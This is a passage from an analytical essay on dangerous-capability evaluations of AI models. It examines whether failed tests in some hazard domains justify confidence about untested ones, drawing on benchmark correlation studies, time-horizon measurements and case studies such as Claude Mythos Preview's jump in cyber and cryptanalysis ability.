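The formula depends on where evaluators decide one route ends and the next begins, and they would have to make that decision even with a complete and stable description of every hazard.

Suppose a model has failed in four of ten domains, including cyberattack, so the upper limit is 53%. The cyber tests covered ten methods of attack. If the developer now lists each method as a separate route, the four failures become 13. The upper limit then falls to 21%, and Laplace's estimate falls from 1/6 to 1/15, even though the developer has run no new tests.

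A critic can likewise split a domain that nobody tested. If the critic lists manipulation as ten separate routes, the tested share of the list falls from 40% to 21%.

| Way of counting | Routes tested | Routes on the list | Share tested | Upper limit on *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten domains, one route each | 4 | 10 | 40% | 53% |
| Cyberattack (tested) split into ten | 13 | 19 | 68% | 21% |
| Manipulation (untested) split into ten | 4 | 19 | 21% | 53% |

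The limits in the last column are approximate, because the formula assumes a list much longer than the number of draws.

This problem affects real data. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) measured how much of a system's expected use falls into situations with too few recorded examples. The data were 1,533 recordings from motion sensors worn by people doing 14 activities. Dividing the activities by the angle of the sensor gave 44 situations, and dividing them again by the intensity of movement gave 78. The estimated blind spot grew because the same recordings were spread across more situations, leaving fewer examples in each. Finer categories had the opposite effect in the cyberattack example, where they made the model look safer.

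In one simulation by Li and colleagues, 5% of sessions contain a fault and the evaluator treats every fault as unique, so the chance of meeting a new one stays at 5% no matter how long testing continues. If the evaluator treated all faults as a single kind, the chance would drop to zero after the first.

The named categories in a benchmark reveal little about how many separate things it measures. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) estimated how many independent differences between models a benchmark can detect. They put the figure at about 1.5 for a function-calling benchmark with 20 named categories, and at most 29 for a benchmark with the single label of practical coding. Only eight or nine of those 29 differences are clearer than chance would produce, but that is still several times the figure for the benchmark with 20 categories.

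Repeating the calculation under several ways of counting is a sensible precaution. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a similar check for software testing, in which researchers vary the unit they sample and see whether the estimate stays about the same. A limit that moves from 53% to 21% under this check mostly reflects the choice of unit.

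A less arbitrary approach would group routes by the abilities they require, counting two routes as one if lacking the same ability would block both. This is the right way to group routes for an inability argument, but evaluators can use it only if they know which abilities each route requires. The sampling argument was attractive because it seemed to work without that knowledge.

### Unequal severity

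The formula counts every route equally, so a small proportion of open routes can still account for most of the danger. If 19 routes could each kill a hundred people and one other could kill a million, a model that can manage only the deadliest route has 5% of the routes open to it.

Evaluators can weight each kind of case. In an illustration using motion-sensor data, Pal and colleagues give a fall a weight of 1 and ordinary walking a weight of 0.2, so a shortage of fall examples counts for more than a shortage of walking examples. Evaluators of AI models could go further and select each route with probability proportional to the damage it could do. The formula would then bound the share of total potential damage open to the model, instead of the share of routes. If the model failed on all 59 routes sampled this way, that share would be below 5% at 95% confidence.

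This would be a better sample than an equal draw, and it offers some support for developers who concentrate on the most severe threats. But it requires estimating the damage from every route on the list, including the neglected ones. It also fails if the damage has no upper limit. Li and colleagues point out that an event can be too rare for any practical sample to detect and still account for most of the expected damage.

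### How many independent domains are there?

The formula also assumes that the results are independent. But models that are good at one difficult task are often good at another, so four failures may have a single cause.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish worked out how much such overlap matters. If *n* independent results each have variance *v*, their average has variance *v*/*n*. If every pair of results has correlation *r*, the variance of the average grows to (*v*/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). The number of independent results that would give the same variance is therefore

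*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If we assume a correlation of 0.7 between each pair of four domains, they count as about 1.3 independent ones, since 4/(1 + 3 × 0.7) = 4/3.1. Adding more domains with the same correlation *r* would barely raise this number, which can never exceed 1/*r*, or about 1.4 here.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar loss among AI models acting as judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges like them could not have raised that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

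Putting the effective number into the zero-success formula gives only a rough estimate for hazard tests, because Kish's calculation concerns averages, not unbroken runs of failures. With 1.3 effective independent domains, the upper limit rises from 53% to about 90%. Adding more domains correlated at 0.7, however many, would not bring it below about 88%.

Yet the correlation that weakens the sampling argument also supports a different one. If all domains draw on a shared ability, a model's failure in one is direct evidence that it would fail in the rest, including those nobody tested. If the correlation were perfect and the thresholds equally demanding, one test would be enough for every domain and the other three would be redundant. A developer can defend either argument, but cannot count four failures as four separate confirmations while also claiming that abilities rise together.

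An invented example shows how the two considerations combine. An evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some broad ability that most hazards require. The model has an 80% chance of being dangerous in any given domain if it has this ability, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Before any tests, the chance that it is dangerous in a particular domain is therefore 27.5%. If the model fails a test in one other domain, that chance falls to about 11%. It falls to 6.4% after a second failure and 5.1% after four.

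The first failed test does the most to lower the chance that the model is dangerous in an untested domain, because it makes the model much less likely to have the broad ability. Later failures lower that chance only a little, and no number of them could bring it below 5%. That 5% reflects the evaluator's assumption about domains where a model can be dangerous without the broad ability, and the only way to check the assumption is to study those domains.

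## Do abilities in different domains rise together?

A model that fails in one domain is more likely to fail in another if a common cause, such as its size or the quality of its training, affects both results. Researchers look for such causes by measuring *cross-domain correlation*, the degree to which models that score higher in one domain also score higher in another. Nearly all the data come from ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where published scores are available for many models.

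### How closely benchmark scores move together

The research group Epoch AI compares each pair of benchmarks using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well the models' rankings on the two benchmarks agree. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Ranks suit this comparison because benchmark scores tend to level off as models approach the maximum.

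Epoch AI compared fewer than 20 benchmarks, chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common, and sorted them into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Models that score well in one category therefore tend to score well in the others.

Five models are too few to give a reliable correlation for any single pair. If five models give a correlation of 0.68, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.98. The medians are steadier because they summarise more than a hundred pairs, but many of those pairs share the same few models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how far a small sample can mislead. Two measures of how safely AI agents behave had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation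 was 0.02 across 18 models.

### Models from different years

Epoch AI also warns that pooling models from different years raises the correlations. METR's tests on long software tasks include models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. If a benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, its ranking is more likely to differ from those of other benchmarks.

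Suppose three models from 2023 and three from 2026 are tested in mathematics and hacking. Every 2026 model beats every 2023 model in both subjects, but within each year, the models' ranking in hacking is the reverse of their ranking in mathematics. The rank correlation between the two subjects is then −1 within each year but 0.54 across all six models.

To correct for this, researchers first predict each model's score on a benchmark from its release date or size. They then correlate the remainders, which show how much better or worse each model did than predicted. Three recent studies used versions of this method. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used 19 sets of reasoning puzzles from a public leaderboard. *One Capability or Many?*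 (Zhu, 2026) used a leaderboard captured in July 2026.

| Study | Scores with complete data | Adjusted for | Average correlation | Share of variation along one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Release date | 0.82, falling to 0.71 | 90%, falling to 77% |
| Kearns | 19 sets of puzzles | Model size | 0.64, falling to 0.48 | 72% before adjustment |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | Release date | 0.79 before adjustment | 74.5%, falling to 59.6% |

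The percentages in the last column are not comparable between rows, because Krakauer divides by all the variation in scores, while Kearns and Zhu divide only by the variation that benchmarks share. The size of Zhu's fall is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. But the correlation remained substantial in both studies that recalculated it.

The adjusted figures are more useful for judging a failed test. A small model from 2023 that fails a biology test is probably weak at hacking too, but an evaluator could have guessed that from its age and size. Unlike the unadjusted correlation, the adjusted one measures only what the failure adds to what the evaluator already knew. This matters most when a developer compares a new model with others of the same generation.

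Krakauer argues that abilities in different domains have begun to correlate less as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, a single dimension accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on. The second figure comes from just four models. Zhu still found one dominant dimension in data from July 2026, with a positive correlation between every pair of benchmarks, so any weakening has been limited.

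### One ability or several

Researchers use principal component analysis, or a related method called factor analysis, to estimate how many separate abilities underlie a set of scores. Principal component analysis replaces many benchmark scores with a few weighted sums, called components. The first component is weighted to capture as much of the difference between models as possible, the second to capture as much as possible of what remains, and so on.

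Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score. The first component accounted for about half the variation in scores. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 for the hardest mathematics problems to 0.30 for graduate-level science questions, so a model that scores high on this component tends to do well on all the benchmarks.

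The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. It had positive weights for tasks in which a model operates a computer or works as an agent, and negative weights for understanding video and for the hardest mathematics. The five highest scorers on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

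Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and scores rise together only because customers want all of these abilities and developers work on them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

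If abilities rise together because they share an underlying cause, a model's failure on biology tests is evidence that it is weak in untested domains too. But the correlation may exist only because developers keep working on every ability at once, and then it could disappear if someone improved just one. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do that by retraining it for a single harmful purpose. In that case, a high correlation among released models would be a poor guide to what the retrained copy can do.

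The general component was already known. Zhu summarises studies from 2023 and 2024 in which Burnell and colleagues found three factors among 29 models on 27 tasks, while Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor among 591 models on 12 tests. Ruan and colleagues used the main components of benchmark scores to predict how models would do on other tasks.

The number of abilities a study finds depends partly on its rule for counting them. A strict rule keeps only factors larger than those in random data of the same size. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single general factor among 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Zhu's data also supported just one under the strict rule. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) used a looser rule, keeping enough factors to explain 85% of the variation, and found eight, including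 long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. An evaluator therefore cannot count the factors in a published study and conclude that that many tests would cover every hazard.

Some subjects depart from the general pattern even when most follow it closely. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, studied 4,272 models that had answered multiple-choice questions in 56 school, university and professional subjects. The median correlation between subjects was 0.916. They also estimated a general ranking of the models and compared it with the ranking for each subject. The correlation was 0.981 for both virology and computer security, but only 0.442 for college mathematics.

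These data probably overstate how closely rankings in different subjects agree among today's leading models. About 98% of the 4,272 models were community variants of a few older open-weight models, so many were closely related. The method also pulls each subject's ranking towards the general one, which raises the figures for subjects such as virology. The low figure for college mathematics could reflect a separate mathematical ability, or many of the models could have been guessing, which would make their ranking partly random.

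Leading models of similar general ability can also differ greatly on a single test. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares models released by mid-2026 on 14 benchmarks. On average, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 97.6% of the best score on each benchmark. But on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, it scored 7.8%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

Zhu hid one of twelve benchmarks at a time and predicted each model's score on it from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation between models. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%. Release date and model size alone accounted for 46%.

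This is good evidence that one ability often predicts another, but evaluators of untested threats are in a worse position than Zhu was. When he hid a work benchmark, he kept the other three among the predictors. He also fitted each prediction using models whose scores on the hidden benchmark he knew. No model has a score for a threat that nobody has tested, so evaluators cannot learn how strongly that threat depends on general ability.

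### What one failure shows about another domain

The normal distribution, or bell curve, gives a rough idea of how much a correlation of 0.68 permits an evaluator to infer. Suppose scores in a tested and an untested domain both follow it, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the average. If a model scores *x* in the tested domain and the correlation is *r*, its likely scores in the untested domain have

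average = *rx*, standard deviation = √(1 − *r*²).

If the tested threshold is the average score and the model falls one standard deviation short of it, *x* is −1. With *r* = 0.68, the model's expected score in the untested domain is −0.68, with a standard deviation of 0.73. An equally hard threshold there is at 0, which is 0.93 of these standard deviations above the expected score. The model therefore has about an 18% chance of reaching it, down from 50% before the test.

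If the threshold in the untested domain is one standard deviation lower, at −1, it lies below the model's expected score. The model then has about a 67% chance of reaching it, down from 84% before the test. So the model is more likely than not to be dangerous in the untested domain, even though it clearly failed in the tested one and the two domains are strongly correlated.

| Correlation | Chance of reaching an equally hard untested threshold | Chance of reaching one that is one standard deviation easier |
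|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 0.48 (Kearns, adjusted for size) | 29% | 72% |
| 0.68 (Epoch AI, across categories) | 18% | 67% |
| 0.79 (Epoch AI, within categories) | 10% | 63% |
| 0.92 (Xie and colleagues, median) | 1% | 58% |

A higher correlation makes a large difference when the two thresholds are equally hard, but only a small one when the untested threshold is easier. With a perfect correlation, the model would be exactly at the easier threshold, and if that threshold were any lower, the model would certainly reach it. Showing that abilities rise together therefore doesn't remove the need to show that the untested threat is at least as hard as the tested one.

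The results also depend on how high the tested threshold is. If it is two standard deviations above the average, a model that falls one standard deviation short is still better than most. That model has about a 4% chance of reaching an equally hard untested threshold and about a 33% chance of reaching one that is one standard deviation easier. These figures are more reassuring because few models reach such high thresholds.

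An inability argument has to cover every untested domain. Suppose there are ten, each with its threshold at the average score, and a single shared ability produces a correlation of 0.68 between every pair of domains. A model that scores one standard deviation below average in the tested domain has an 18% chance of reaching the threshold in any one untested domain, but about a 63% chance of reaching it in at least one of the ten. If the ten results were independent, each with the same 18% chance, that figure would be about 86%. The shared ability lowers this chance, but not nearly enough to support the claim that the model would fall short in all ten.

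### Similar growth from different levels

A correlation between two benchmarks shows whether models that score higher on one tend to score higher on the other, but not how good the models are at either task. Two benchmarks can rank every model in the same order even if all the models do very well on one and very badly on the other. To compare ability levels across domains, evaluators need a common scale.

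METR measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a human professional. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extends this measure from software to several other fields, using nine existing benchmarks. METR fitted a curve in which a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed the curve was as steep as for its own software tasks, with the odds of failure multiplying by about 1.8 each time task length doubles.

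In data up to about March 2025, the leading models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics contests and science questions, and these were doubling every two to six months. In tasks that required operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving system was improving much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months.

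A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings. If ability doubles every four months, the weaker domain is almost two years behind the stronger one. Scores in both would still rise together from one generation of models to the next, and their correlation could be close to 1. But a model with a two-minute horizon in computer use could have a 100-minute horizon in programming, so it would pass a one-hour threshold in programming and fail it in computer use.

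METR notes that inaccurate mouse clicks may explain the gap. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, found that they caused 75% of the failures it examined. A model that clicks inaccurately could still be quite capable at tasks it can do by typing commands. However, models also did poorly on a benchmark that let them read the structure of web pages directly, so clicking may not be the whole explanation.

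The estimates are rough, especially for computer use. METR says that benchmarks tend to be easier for models than real work, and that it examined few domains where models were weak. The comparison shows that large gaps in ability level exist, but not how common they are across the tasks that might matter for harm.

More recent measurements have focused on software and cyberattack. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that METR, using a larger set of tasks released in January 2026, shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon for cyber tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI compares this with METR's figure of 4.2 months for software over the same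 period. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found that ability at offensive cyber tasks had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024.

The similar growth rates only weakly support inferences across hazard domains. Hacking and programming require many of the same skills, and METR's tasks include cybersecurity. None of these series covers biology. In 2026, METR's regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still referred readers to the earlier comparison for other fields. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so this scale can no longer measure the strongest models precisely, even in software.

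### Whether the figures apply to dangerous tasks

The correlations above come almost entirely from harmless tasks. Of the nearly 195,000 benchmark questions in *Bench-2-CoP*, only 31 concerned cyberattacks, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and five concerned autonomy. A correlation between mathematics and coding therefore doesn't establish one between biology and hacking, which would need its own evidence.

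The closest evidence comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which tested 26 chat models with multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. It also calculated each model's general capability score from 12 ordinary benchmarks. The rank correlation between general capability and scores on the hazard questions was 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. The average correlation between the ordinary benchmarks was 0.675, so hazardous knowledge rose with general ability at least as closely as ordinary skills did with one another.

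These figures also limit how far biology and cybersecurity can diverge. If two domains have correlations *a* and *b* with the same general score, the correlation between them must lie between

*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) and *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

With *a* = 0.875 and *b* = 0.860, the correlation between the two domains could be anywhere from 0.51 to almost 1. It would be about 0.75 if general ability were their only connection. This is fairly strong evidence that a model with little hazardous knowledge of biology also had little of cybersecurity. But the models ranged from half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to well over a hundred billion, and the biology scores correlated at 0.911 with the computing power used in training. Among models of similar size, the correlation between the two domains could be much lower.

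Knowing facts about a weapon is also different from helping someone make one. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology, measuring what each model knew, how well it resisted attempts to extract hazardous content, and how usable that content was when the model complied. The three measures correlated at 0.33 to 0.56, even though they concerned the same hazard domain.

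Part of this is unsurprising, because resistance measures a safeguard, not an ability. The results for usable content are more relevant. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose in every model family while the usability of harmful content stayed within an 8.6-point range, so knowledge scores may be a poor guide to how much practical help a model can give. The usability scores are also imperfect, because the AI judge rated the content 18.4 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than human experts did.

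Few published studies report how scores on full biology, cyber and autonomy tests correlate across the same models. Jin and colleagues included a cyber trial, but with only three models. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so the trial could not have given a useful estimate. With about 35 models, a correlation of 0.68 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.83. The models would also have to come from about the same period to avoid the pooling problem.

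*PropensityBench* (2025) compares the same models in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and self-proliferation, where a model spreads copies of itself, but it measures whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities, not whether they would succeed. The correlation between general ability and safer choices was only about 0.10, so even if general ability is a good guide to what a model knows, it is a poor guide to how the model will behave.

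Researchers cannot calculate a correlation when a test is so hard that every model scores zero. In OpenAI's comparison, for example, no model solved any of the cyber range scenarios unaided. Researchers can use easier tasks on which models' scores differ, but they must then assume that the same correlation holds at the level of ability where the danger begins.

Safety work can also break the correlation. Ren and colleagues point out that tests of hazardous knowledge help developers measure how well they have suppressed it, for example by "unlearning", which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. A developer who removes virology from a model makes it fail biology tests without making it worse at hacking or persuasion. Developers are most likely to do this in the domains they test. A failure caused by such suppression is hardly evidence of weakness in a domain where nobody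 suppressed the model's knowledge.

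## Has one dangerous ability ever run ahead of the others?

Scores in different domains tend to rise together, but one model can still be much stronger in one domain than its other results would suggest. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, looked like such a model. Largely because of its skill at cyberattack, Anthropic did not release it to the public and instead gave access to a limited group of partners, who used it to find and repair flaws in important software.

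Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision. The ability that worried Anthropic most was in a domain where it had set no threshold.

### A jump in cyberattack

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Several of the comparisons people had used to argue that the two models were equally good tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

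Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a large improvement. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could attack a well-defended network.

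Mythos Preview at first failed Cooling Tower, another AISI simulation, which involves industrial control systems. AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking such systems, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary computer network that came before them. Epoch AI notes that AISI later reported three complete successes in ten attempts.

Some of the jump in cyberattack ability was probably part of a general jump in capability. Anthropic's own index of general capability also rose unusually fast, at between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where the company divided the data. Cyberattack ability can therefore be ahead of its own trend without being ahead of abilities in other domains.

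### Finding flaws and exploiting them

To break into a program, an attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the program should not allow. Most of Mythos Preview's measured improvement was in writing exploits.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, compare Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model. They asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws it had already found in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, describe this ability as a step change and one of the main reasons for Mythos Preview's restricted release.

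The evidence that AI has become better at finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so they may simply have searched harder. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already checked, got only one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

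Opus 4.6 succeeded at finding software flaws but failed at the closely related task of writing exploits for them. An evaluator who tested only its exploit writing would have recorded almost complete failure, even though Carlini and colleagues had already sent Firefox's developers 112 flaws that the model had found, all of them genuine. A skilled attacker could have written the exploits without the model's help.

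### Two explanations for the jump

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these abilities, which they attribute to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy.

A rival hypothesis is that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattacks, using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens whatever leads to success. Cyberattack suits this method well, because a computer can check whether an attack worked and there is plenty of software to practise on. Direct training would also explain why the gains were largest in cyberattack, substantial in programming and smaller in most other areas. But this is speculation from outside the company, and Anthropic's researchers are better placed to know how they trained the model. Their statement is partly compatible with a middle position, that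 the model practised finding and fixing bugs, which would develop many of the skills an attacker needs.

If the general explanation is right, a model can become dangerous in a domain that its developer never trained it for. Its abilities in other domains that depend on programming, reasoning and autonomy may have improved at the same time, whether or not anyone tested them.

If the targeted explanation is right, a model's untested abilities are less likely to have jumped by accident. But someone could then retrain an open-weight model to produce a similar jump in another domain, particularly one where a computer can check the results. This would be harder in biology, where checking often requires a laboratory.

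### The same model in biology and AI research

Mythos Preview also improved on Opus 4.6 in biology and AI research, but the published gains there were less dramatic than the one in exploit writing.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 | 181 |
| Average steps completed in AISI's 32-step attack | 16 | 22 |
| Two long virology tasks (maximum score 1) | 0.79 and 0.91 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
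| Virology questions with images (maximum score 1) | 0.483 | 0.574 |
| Critical errors, out of 18 possible, in protocols by biologists using the model | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Insights rediscovered in an unpublished machine-learning problem | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The measured gains in the table were uneven. They can't be used to measure how far cyber ability moved ahead of biological ability, because the scores have no common scale and a model that already scores 0.91 out of 1 has little room to improve.

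Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and applied safeguards anyway. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, which could do far more damage than COVID-19.

More than a dozen experts questioned the model to help the company decide. Their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that the model saved a specialist meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. The model was good at combining published research from several fields. But it tended to propose complicated plans rather than simple ones, stated guesses too confidently and had trouble telling promising ideas from unworkable ones.

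In AI research, the threshold was the ability to compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview fell short, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model. The model had exceeded the human benchmarks on nearly all the automated tests, so those tests could no longer be used as evidence that it lacked the ability. The company relied mainly on its staff's experience instead. One of 18 employees surveyed thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

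Anthropic judged the model too dangerous to release because of its cyber abilities, even though it fell below the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research. Its abilities may have been less uneven than those verdicts suggest, because helping to design an unprecedented weapon may be much harder than exploiting a browser. But a developer who had tested only for novel weapons and automated research would have seen the model fail both tests and missed the cyber danger.

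### Cryptography

Cryptanalysis is the search for ways to break the mathematical methods that keep data private. It would seem to belong to the cyber domain, and some older cyber tests include tasks labelled "cryptography". *Cybench* (2024), a widely used set of hacking exercises, has 16 among its 40 tasks. But in these tasks, the model has to exploit mistakes in how someone used or programmed a cipher rather than find a fault in the cipher's mathematics.

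Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) found similar limits in other earlier work. Several tests used toy ciphers, including one that people have known how to break since the 19th century, and others used puzzles with planted weaknesses. Their benchmark, *CryptanalysisBench*, published in July, was the first systematic test of leading models on real cryptographic schemes. Most of its 191 tasks are built from schemes entered in competitions run by NIST, the US standards agency.

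Experts already knew practical attacks on 49 of these schemes, and the five models in the study each broke between 32 and 42 of them. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, broke the fewest. Some of these successes may reflect memory of published attacks, but two models independently found an attack on a scheme called SpoC that was new as far as the researchers knew.

By then Mythos Preview had gone further. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that had survived two years of expert review. The model found the attack in about 60 hours, supervised by a researcher who did not specialize in that kind of cryptography. The attack reduced the estimated number of steps needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no working system was at risk.

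The model also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. In the first runs it kept answering that there was nothing to find, and it succeeded only after the researcher repeatedly told it to look for something new. An evaluator who stopped after those runs would have recorded a failure.

The November 2026 results came from an internal research version of Claude and concerned lattice cryptography. Lattices are regular grids of points, and in hundreds of dimensions some questions about them are extremely hard to answer. Cryptographers use these questions to build systems that should resist quantum computers, including two NIST standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that Anthropic published four papers. One describes a new quantum attack, and the other three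 support the security of lattice systems.

The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, so its running time grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger. For a problem of size *n*, an exponential method might take 2^*n* steps, and a quasi-polynomial one *n*^(log *n*). If *n* is 1,024 and the logarithm is to base 2, that is 2^1024 steps and 2^100 steps. The real attack's running time has further terms, so it takes vastly more steps than in this example.

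The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, assessed the work before publication. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack falls far short of compromising the NIST standards. Even against the smallest versions of the standards, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. That is many more than the best earlier attacks need, and even those are far from practical. The panel expects the attack to improve, but does not know whether improvements will ever make the standards easier to break. It recommends that organisations continue to adopt the standards. NIST (2026) also assessed the results and remains confident in the standards.

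Separate findings do concern cryptography now in use. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They have not published the details. The companies say the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US security agencies had also said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but urged a faster move to the newer standards.

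Mythos Preview was already very good at hacking, and cryptanalysis combines hacking with mathematics, another field in which models were improving quickly, so cryptography is not an example of a weak model with a hidden strength. No failed test had given anyone false reassurance about cryptanalysis. Evaluators had cyber tests, and even tasks labelled "cryptography", but no systematic test of this ability until models already had it. A developer who treated strong results in hacking and mathematics as a reason to test cryptanalysis would have discovered the ability sooner.

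### Specialised biological models

Some AI models are strong in one field and have almost no ability outside it. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Other models predict what biological sequences do, or propose new sequences. These models learned from biological data instead of general text, so they cannot write a phishing email or plan a break-in. Such a model would fail every test of cyberattack and autonomy, but those failures would not be evidence about its ability in biology.

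The correlations between benchmark scores come from general-purpose language models, which are trained on similar collections of text and code. These correlations are no reason to expect a similar pattern in models trained only on protein or DNA sequences.

A specialised model does not make a threat possible by itself, because someone still has to choose a goal, obtain materials and do laboratory work. Anthropic describes the ability to design biological sequences as a necessary but not sufficient early indicator of danger. It also notes that sequence design is an early step in many threat routes, so an improvement there increases the risk from all of them.

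General-purpose models are beginning to do some of this specialised work. Anthropic and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, gave Mythos Preview a small set of measurements of RNA sequences and asked it to predict how well other sequences would work and to design better ones. The model had to write and train its own predictive model to do this. On average, it scored above the 75th percentile of 57 human specialists in both prediction and design, though below the best of them. Experts had found it poor at judging which scientific ideas would work, so its abilities were uneven even within biology.

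A user could also have a general-purpose model plan the work and operate a specialised one. Each might fail a test that the pair would pass, for example if the general-purpose model could not design good sequences and the specialised model could not follow instructions. A test of a general-purpose model without specialised tools may therefore underestimate what its users can do.

### Thresholds crossed by late 2026

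GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, has reached the higher of the company's two thresholds only in cybersecurity.

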